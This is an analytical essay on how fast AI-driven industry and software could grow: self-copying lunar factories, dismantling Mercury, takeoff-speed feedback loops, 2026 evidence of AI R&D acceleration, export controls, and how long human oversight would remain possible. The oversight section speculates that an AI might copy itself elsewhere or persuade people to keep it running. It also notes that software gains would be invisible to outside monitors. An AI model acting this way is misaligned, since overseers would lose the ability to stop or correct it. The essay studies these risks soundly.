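Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, found a way to land much less than 100 tons. Their first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and is too small to copy itself. It consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These make a second set of machines from crude alloys, and the new machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals for the same work. Later generations make better materials and more complicated parts, until the industry can make everything it uses.

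At first, people on Earth control the robots. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so the operators work with a simulated robot, and the real one copies its movements. AGI would remove the need for operators.

Metzger and colleagues used a spreadsheet to model the build-up, with a new generation every two years. In one case the machines work as fast as they can, and in the other they work half the time.

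| | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total landed from Earth | 12 tonnes | 41 tonnes |
| Industry at the end of the build-up | 156 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots | 60 | up to 100,000 |

At full speed, the industry grows from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in about 12 years, doubling roughly once a year. Metzger and colleagues then assume that it triples every year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. At that rate, it would use as much energy as the United States after another 11 years.

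The model assumes that the machines get enough sunlight to run 70% of the time, which is possible only on the best polar peaks. Reducing this to 40%, a typical figure nearer the equator, shrinks the final industry by more than a factor of ten, because the loss compounds with every generation.

Printing speed matters as much. In the model, each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues calculate that a 300-kilogram printer working at 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time would print its own weight in about three months, but at that rate it would take nearly six. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which should be much faster.

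Launch costs would be modest. Landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four to low Earth orbit, so landing 41 tonnes would require launching 164 tonnes, which would cost about $250 million at early-2026 prices. The study leaves out the costs of landing and of developing the machines, which would be much higher. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that a crewed outpost and the industrial hardware together would cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

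The model's weakest point is electronics. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the Moon to make 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%, rather than deriving these figures from the model. They expect robots to build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth, where only ASML can build the best ones. They accept that the first lunar chips would be much cruder than Earth's. Such chips might be good enough for robots but would be poorly suited to AI satellites.

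### What a small imported share does

Electronics make up about 5% of the weight of Metzger's first set of machines. If a 100-tonne factory doubled every year and always imported this 5%, it would add 51,200 tonnes of machinery in its tenth year and need 2,560 tonnes of electronics. Landing those electronics on the Moon would require putting four times their weight into low Earth orbit, which would take about 68 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each.

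The last column of the next table shows the flights needed if the Moon makes 99% of its electronics, so that imports fall to 0.05% of the weight.

| Year | Machinery added | Flights if it imports 5% | Flights if it imports 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51,200 tonnes | 68 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.6 million tonnes | 2,200 | 22 |
| 20 | 52 million tonnes | 70,000 | 700 |
| 25 | 1.7 billion tonnes | 2.2 million | 22,000 |

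Cutting the lunar factory's imports a hundredfold delays the point at which launches from Earth limit its growth by only 6.6 doublings, or less than seven months if it doubles monthly. After that, the factory can grow only as fast as launches do. If launches doubled every 22 months, as SpaceX's Falcon launches did, a factory that could double every month would take 22 months instead.

AI chips are different because they weigh so little. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its bare processor contains about 1.5 grams of silicon. Memory and packaging add much more, but the finished chips would still be a small part of the mass of a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Rockets could therefore carry enough chips for a very large lunar industry, though making those chips would be harder than transporting them.

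Under SpaceX's plan, every chip comes from a fab on Earth. A terawatt of new satellites a year would need chips drawing more than 30 times as much power as those AI data centres were on course to add in 2026. If chip output doubled every year, reaching that level would take five years. At the 30% annual growth ASML plans for its EUV machines, it would take more than 13. The Moon could supply panels and radiators much faster than Earth supplied chips, but the extra panels and radiators would add no compute without chips to use them.

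### From a seed to a terawatt

Now suppose that chips are not a problem, whether because fabs on Earth have multiplied or because the Moon makes its own. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a terawatt of satellites weighs 40 million tonnes. The fastest plan is to make nothing but factories until they weigh as much as the satellites will, then switch entirely to satellites. From a 100-tonne seed, the first part takes:

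log₂(40,000,000 / 100) ≈ 18.6 doublings

Making the satellites takes another 1.4 doubling times, for a total of 20.

| Seed | Satellite weight per kilowatt | Time if factories double yearly | Time if they double monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 tonnes | 40 kg | 24 years | 24 months |
| 100 tonnes | 40 kg | 20 years | 20 months |
| 1,000 tonnes | 40 kg | 17 years | 17 months |
| 100 tonnes | 10 kg | 18 years | 18 months |

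SpaceX's ratio of 10 kilograms per kilowatt matches that of an older design published by the National Space Society. In that design, a factory in space uses lunar materials to produce about 100,000 tons a year, enough for one 10-gigawatt solar power satellite. The satellite would send its power to Earth and carry no computers, so the match is better evidence for the mass of solar panels than for the mass of data centres.

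Yearly doublings are consistent with Metzger's model, but monthly doublings are much more speculative. Each 7.7-tonne set of machines would have to make about 10 kilograms of parts an hour, compared with 4 in the model, and robots would have to assemble them without delay. Energy would also be a problem. The first set in the model uses 58 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of parts, so a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would have to run for 27 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, ten times as long as it would take to generate the energy used to launch it. An industry that depended on such satellites for power could not double in less than about three weeks.

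With yearly doublings, building on the Moon would not be a faster way to reach the first terawatt. AI data centres on Earth would grow from 60 gigawatts to a terawatt in about four doublings, and Starship could launch the whole terawatt from Earth in under seven years at 40,000 flights a year. A lunar factory would be tiny for most of its 20 years of growth. It would become useful far beyond a terawatt, where launches from Earth would take too much energy and computing on the ground would approach the Earth's heat limit.

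### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose going far beyond lunar industry by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a Dyson swarm, which is many solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They wanted to show that a civilisation could power probes to other galaxies, which would make it more puzzling that no aliens have reached us.

Their calculation assumes that:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
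- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy and beam it back to the planet.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material into space, at 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Making the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

Under these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The swarm would then supply about 1.3 × 10^26 watts, which is 51 doublings above what AI data centres were on course to need at the end of 2026.

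The five-year lag determines how fast the swarm grows. Sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth, and a collector weighs 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so a collector can supply the energy to lift the material for another one in only 2.7 days. Without any lag, the swarm could double in less than two days. With the five-year lag, the lag formula gives a doubling time of eight and a half months. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes 55 doublings, or about 40 years by this rough check, somewhat longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's 31. With a one-year lag, it would take about 11 years.

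The 31 years begin only once the necessary technology exists. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will develop AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia, and that machines can eventually do anything people can. They cite NASA's 1980 proposal for a lunar factory in support, but no one has built even that factory.

### Would Mercury melt first?

The strongest objection comes from *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman. Near the end of the project, the swarm sends a large part of the Sun's output to Mercury. If all of that energy became heat there, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

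The temperature that the launchers can survive therefore limits how much power they can use. Dismantling the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The table gives the time needed under two assumptions about how much of the energy lifts material rather than becoming heat. The share is half in thequantummilkman's estimate and a tenth in Armstrong and Sandberg's.

| Surface temperature | If half the energy lifts material | If a tenth does |
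|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock melts) | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (rock boils) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (everything melts) | 53 years | 480 years |

The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because factories could process much of the material in space, where the heat would not warm the planet. But even the first column rules out 31 years, and the equipment that receives the power would probably fail well below 4,000 kelvin. Storing the heat inside Mercury wouldn't help for long, because the entire planet would melt within hours at full power.

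Lighter collectors would avoid most of the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury evenly around the Sun, rather than calculating what a collector needs. They suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. If the collectors were 100 times lighter, builders would need only 1% of the planet. Lifting that much would take about 14 years at 2,000 kelvin if half the energy did useful work, and about 130 years if a tenth did.

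Making the computers light enough would be harder. Even if builders used every kilogram of Mercury, a swarm that ran computers on all its power could weigh at most 2.6 kilograms per kilowatt, including chips and radiators. That is about a fifteenth of the weight per kilowatt assumed for satellites near the Earth. Stronger sunlight would allow smaller panels, but the radiators would have to shed just as much heat.

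Builders could also mine asteroids, as thequantummilkman suggests. Removing material from small bodies takes less energy per kilogram because their gravity is weak, and they lose heat more easily because they have more surface area for their mass. But the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, and sunlight there is roughly 50 times weaker than at Mercury.

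## What the limits imply for the speed of takeoff

New factories take years to build, whether on Earth or the Moon, but better software can improve AI on chips that already exist. The speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to vastly beyond it, therefore depends on how much software can improve AI before further progress requires more hardware.

### Three feedback loops

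Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought describe three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better software for existing chips, design better chips and chipmaking tools, and, with robots, build more fabs and the power stations and mines they depend on. Each raises effective compute, which allows more and better AI workers to continue the work.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Physical limits | Room to grow | Chance of acceleration |
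|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 3 months to train a new model | chips for experiments and training | 10^12-fold | 50% |
| Better chip technology | many months to bring designs into fabs and make the chips | energy per operation, heat on the chip | 10^6-fold | 65% |
| More chips | years to build fabs | chipmaking tools, minerals, energy, waste heat | 10^5-fold on Earth | 80% |

The chances are Forethought's rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and conflict. A feedback loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. Chip production passes this test if its robots improve even slightly, as long as raw materials do not become much harder to obtain. For chip technology, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011,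 while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is nearly five doublings of output for each doubling of investment. Forethought expects a lower return in future, because AI would supply only the intellectual part of the investment and chips are now closer to their limits.

The room for software improvement is the least certain figure. Forethought estimates that a person uses about 10^24 operations to learn, and supposes that the first AI as good as the best humans will take 10^29 to train. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible.

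### A combined trajectory

Suppose that full automation arrives when AI data centres need 60 gigawatts, as they were on course to do at the end of 2026, and the world uses 18 terawatts of energy. Industry takes four years to double for the first time, while it converts to making machines. After that it doubles every 1.2 years with today's methods, or every 16 days if all of industry can keep up with Binder's solar design. Growth ends when solar panels cover all land and deliver 6 petawatts:

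log₂(6,000 / 18) ≈ 8.4 doublings

An industry already growing at full speed would need about ten years for this at the slow rate and 19 weeks at the fast one. If the first doubling takes four years, the totals rise to 13 years and 4.3 years.

Compute can grow much more than energy, because AI can take a larger share of the energy and chips can do more with each joule. The next table assumes that AI eventually uses 80% of the power and that chips become 200 times as efficient, the limit Ho and colleagues estimate for present chip technology.

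| Source of growth in compute | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More energy | 333 | 8.4 |
| Larger share for AI (from 0.33% to 80%) | 240 | 7.9 |
| More operations per joule | 200 | 7.6 |
| Total | 16 million | 23.9 |

Diverting four-fifths of today's electricity would provide 5.5 of the 7.9 doublings that come from a larger share. The other 2.4 would not be possible until solar panels replaced the fuels that now supply most of the world's energy.

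On the slow path, compute doubles 24 times in 13 years, or once every six and a half months. The stock of AI compute doubled every 7.6 months in 2025, so an industrial explosion with today's methods would make compute grow only slightly faster than it did in 2025. The 2025 pace depends on giving AI a growing share of chips and power, which cannot continue for 13 years unless industry itself grows.

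On the fast path, chips become the limiting factor. If the total power that AI chips can use doubles every year during the conversion, it reaches 960 gigawatts after four years. It would then have to double every ten days to keep up with the solar panels, but a wafer spends three months in the fab. The next table shows how long AI would take to use 80% of the final power supply if chip capacity took longer than ten days to double.

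| After year four, installed chips double every | Industry doubles every 1.2 years | Industry doubles every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| as fast as needed | 13 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.2 months | 13 years | 6.3 years |
| 6.2 months | 13 years | 10 years |
| 12 months | 16 years | 16 years |

The middle two rates come from the lag formula, for chipmaking tools that repay their cost in five weeks. The first assumes a wait of three months between paying for a tool and getting chips from it, and the second assumes 18 months. If chips doubled only once a year, solar panels that doubled every 16 days would add no compute. The assumed delay in making chips therefore affects the fast path more than any other assumption.

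On the slow path, consumption matters more. Enough consumption to stretch industry's doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years would add more than seven years. A conversion that took 2.4 or 5.8 years instead of four would change the total time on either path by less than two years. If chips were five times more or less efficient than assumed, the final amount of compute would change by 2.3 doublings. If governments stopped growth at 2 petawatts of waste heat, growth would end roughly one doubling early, depending on how reflective the ground under the panels was.

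### Software research with fixed hardware

During the four years of conversion, AI research could move much faster than industry. Whether it would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on a number that Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency r times, so an r of 1.2 means 1.2 doublings. If software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of making new discoveries grows faster than the number of AI researchers, and progress slows.

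In 2025, Davidson and a colleague estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. The next table shows what these values imply for a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | thousands of years |
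| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

The last figure in the table is too short because it implies that the tenth doubling of efficiency would take a day, while a new leading model takes about three months to train. Developers can improve a finished model faster than that, but probably not every day. In the rest of the table, a thousandfold gain could take anywhere from under a year to practically forever, so the estimates leave the timing very uncertain.

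The first doubling could plausibly take three months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long it takes to halve the computation needed for a given level of performance, ranging from six to eight months. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. But the present pace is disputed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, while tenfold or more is possible according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

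### The need for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training trial models, which takes chips. Ten times as many researchers could propose ten times as many ideas, but on the same hardware they could not run ten times as many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe the effect:

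pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 13 times as fast. If r is 2 when researchers and their compute grow together, it falls to 1.1 when only the number of researchers grows. Davidson's estimate of 1.2 is already for intellectual work alone, so it doesn't need this reduction.

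A stricter version of the argument holds that labour and compute cannot replace each other at all, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Evidence on this came in the autumn of 2026 from METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that they attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson argues that this rules out the strict version, because the pace of progress doubled without faster growth in compute, though compute could still become a bottleneck later.

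The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered the speed-up to 1.4-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

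Tadepalli also disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but companies also use compute for experiments. As AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that these extra chips would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. They would also weaken Davidson's reply, which assumes that only labour sped up. Anthropic certainly had more chips to give, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. How much of this went to experiments is unknown.

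Even a real doubling in the pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff estimate a similar speed-up of 12 times, although self-reports are unreliable and Cotra's calculation assumes that experiments matter. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives a more cautious estimate, arguing that Anthropic's eightfold increase in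 code merged per day implies that AI coding tools make each researcher more than twice as productive.

### Discoveries that need larger models

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of the computation in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. Measurements of past software progress include this benefit from ever-larger training runs, so they could overstate how fast software would improve on fixed hardware.

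Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure progress every few months, because training runs do not grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year. Comparing the new model's training compute with what last year's algorithms would have needed to match it gives a gain of about 3.3 times. Running the new algorithms on last year's compute gives a gain of 2.5 times. For the same growth in research inputs, using the second figure would lower r by about a quarter, which could still take an estimate of 1.2 below 1.

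The kind of work that produced past gains matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the data and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. They think better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which would matter much less with fixed hardware. Data might keep improving, since automated researchers could use small models to test many ways of selecting it. But Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful selection.

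### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives its models' pretraining loss over the years, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

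AI may have contributed to this, but the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining gains. A forum user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. It could then have applied two years of human research at once, on chips it had not yet fully used. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so there was a lot of catching up to do. The text sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that OpenAI's way of measuring the curve produced its shape.

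*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The two measures diverged again in 2026, when loss broke from its trend and two capability indices did not. To explain the gap, METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through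 a problem in writing before they answer.

Prices provide a second kind of evidence. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average, or 47% a quarter. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

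Better software is only one cause of these falling prices. Chips also became cheaper, and competition cut profit margins. One of Roodman and Bye's readers added that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts for some of these effects by using only open models, which many companies can offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left software gains of about threefold a year. If the same applied to Epoch AI's data, software would account for a little over two-fifths of the halvings in cost.

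The loss data and the prices show that progress is fast and may be getting faster, but r also depends on how much research went into that progress. They also don't show what would happen with fixed hardware, because the world's stock of AI chips was growing rapidly throughout. AI companies could provide better evidence by training models with their newest algorithms on a previous year's compute and publishing the results, as Davidson proposes.

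### Slow, fast and stepped takeoffs

People who expect a fast takeoff rely on the software loop. 80,000 Hours describes their typical forecast as an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial one. Davidson's milder 2025 estimate was that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of progress, and possibly as many as ten. At the recent pace of software progress, three years' worth would let the chips that run 10 million digital workers run about 270 million. Cotra calculates that extending the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Slow factories would not prevent a takeoff this fast, but it would require r to stay above 1 through many doublings and AI researchers to find ways to learn more from each experiment.

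The slower forecast, which is more common among economists, is that software, technology and industry will speed up together over five to 20 years, mainly through more chips and robots. It requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. It also requires r to be below 1, or the need for experiments to slow research soon after automation. The slow path in the combined trajectory is close to this view. If software also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would double about every three and a half months for 13 years. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, so AI progress would stay near its recent pace for more than a decade.

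Forethought also considers a stepped takeoff plausible. Software improves perhaps a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and AI advances quickly again only once better chips or new factories arrive. This requires r to start above 1 and fall below it as discoveries get harder or experiments become a bottleneck. Of the three forecasts, this one best fits the evidence of 2026, because AI already seems to be speeding up research and nothing yet shows that this could continue for long without more chips. Davidson thinks the evidence makes a lasting software explosion more likely, but says it "still could go either way".

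The pause between steps could last years. With an r of 1.2, the thousandfold gain would take 19 months, by which time industry would be less than halfway through its first doubling. Chip output would keep growing during the pause, so progress would slow but not stop. The length of the pause would depend on how capable AI was when the pause began. Binder's 16-day solar system assumes decades of engineering progress, and the chip industry would need a similar redesign to keep up with it. If the first burst produced AI that could do that engineering in a year or two, industry could move to the fast path soon after its conversion. If software progress stalled earlier, industry would start on the slow path and speed up only as human and AI engineers worked out better designs.

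## How long oversight would remain possible

If software progress came in bursts with years between them, people would have time to decide what they wanted built, but they would also need the means to enforce that decision. The oversight window is the time during which people can still see what AI systems and their owners are building, understand what it is for, and stop or reverse it. The window ends when people lose any one of these abilities.

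Oversight includes the abilities to monitor an AI build-out, stop it and reverse it, and people could lose these at different times. Satellites might still photograph new solar fields long after officials had lost the power to close them. A government might be able to switch off a data centre without knowing what the models inside it were doing. Reversing is harder than stopping, because cutting the power stops chips immediately, but nobody can recall a model that others have already copied.

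### What a build-out would reveal

Compute growth depends on slow, heavy industries, which makes it easier to oversee. Chip factories take years to build, and ASML's order book shows roughly how much advanced chip capacity is coming long before anyone installs it. Large power supplies are also hard to hide, because even Binder's fast solar design needs 25 square kilometres of panels per gigawatt.

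In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI directs human workers, who could report what they saw or refuse to continue. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so much of this work would probably happen elsewhere even if American companies led in AI, and several governments would have authority over parts of it. The workers would provide less protection after the first few years, as robots replaced them.

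By the turnpike theorem, an industrial build-out looks much the same in its early stages whatever its final goal. Inspectors could therefore see a rival's factories and measure their capacity quite well, but still not know what the rival planned to do with them.

Citizens could lose control even if their government kept it. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore the public, and full automation could put every government in that position.

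### Chip export controls as a test

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These restrictions are a real-world test of how much a government can achieve by controlling a scarce technology.

For four years, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but let them rent the same chips in data centres abroad. In November, BIS (2026) introduced a rule meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because BIS saw a risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and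 Thailand would pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer might still rent amounts below the threshold at many unconnected sites, though this would suit running models better than training them.

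The controls seem to cause delays. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives a similar outlook for the whole Chinese industry.

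Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the chip rule and new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets developers use capabilities that their rivals paid to create.

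Governments have less experience controlling the models themselves. The November rule formally abolished an export category that the previous administration had created in January 2025 for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the US government can act quickly against a single model. Binder mentions that it temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of the model's hacking abilities, though the model had already been released days earlier.

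Export controls can delay a rival by months, perhaps by years if governments close loopholes sooner. They are much weaker evidence that governments could slow the growth of compute worldwide, because when chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company cannot buy goes to someone else. To slow it, the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to restrict their own companies and allies.

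### Software that changes first

Overseers who relied on satellite images and order books would miss an AI that improved while running on chips already installed. Software could become far more efficient before industry had doubled once, while the data centres looked the same from outside and drew about the same power.

Outsiders would then depend on what the AI companies told them. METR's study of Anthropic showed that a company can let evaluators in and still keep most of the best evidence out of the report they publish. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would decline once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The reader was explaining how a leading country could keep its lead, but the same change would leave nobody able to blow the whistle.

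Even a superintelligent AI would at first run in data centres that depend on people for power and spare parts. People might therefore still be able to stop it after they could no longer understand it. That would help only if they realised in time that they needed to act, and if the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded them to leave it running.

### The price of restraint

Stopping a build-out is also costly for a country whose rivals continue. In the two-country example from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the country that reinvests only half its output grows at 0.40 per year instead of 0.80. The ratio of the two countries' outputs after t years is:

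e^((0.80 − 0.40) × t)

This comes to 2.2 after two years and 7.4 after five. If full reinvestment allowed industry to double every 16 days, the gap would double every 32 days.

In a podcast, Forethought's researchers suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That fits the past, when countries took about 30 years to double their output and improved their technology along the way. In Binder's example, technology stays fixed and the richer country has twice as many factories, so it would have no technological lead, though having twice as many weapons would still be a serious advantage.

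Restraint slows growth much less in the first years than later. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, capping investment at half of output delays the first doubling by only two or three months, because the industries that make machinery are still too small to use much more. Restraint would have its full effect on a country's growth only once those industries had grown.

Binder doubts that an agreement would hold. Even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and the potential profits would keep tempting governments to give in.

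### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how far a leader could pull ahead without attacking anyone. If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But growth might accelerate as an economy gets larger, because a larger economy can build more robots and do more research. Forethought illustrates this with the formula:

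Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly growth accelerates. Suppose one bloc has 60% of the world's output and the other has 40%. By the time the smaller bloc's output doubles, the larger bloc's has quadrupled and makes up 75% of the total. When the smaller bloc's output has grown 2.5-fold, the larger bloc's has grown tenfold and makes up 86%.

If the rest of the world trades freely, it grows as one large economy, so a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise its share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

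Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's example, the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months, while one that doubled every 16 days would recover in less than four weeks. A fast-growing country might therefore accept the loss.

Forethought is more convinced by the objection that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and foreign factories would use them to build new kinds of machines that local engineers could study. The leader could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The remote-access rule is a step toward this, but it took four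 years, which suggests that such an effort would fail to stop much of the copying.

A leader would also need help from companies such as ASML and TSMC. Much of what they know exists only in their employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and rebuilding their factories from scratch would take even a very capable AI months. The companies could demand a large share of the profits, or wait for the second-placed AI developer to catch up and deal with it instead. The leader might try to buy them, hire away their staff or outbid them for their suppliers' parts. How well that worked would depend on how long the leader remained the only developer with superintelligence, because during that time the companies could not get a competing offer from another one.

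Forethought considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the rest of the world stood still, the company would need 8.6 doublings to match it. That would take ten years at Binder's rate for today's methods, but less than five months if the company's capital doubled every 16 days. Forethought thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene, although it later judged fast enough growth more plausible if a software explosion came first.

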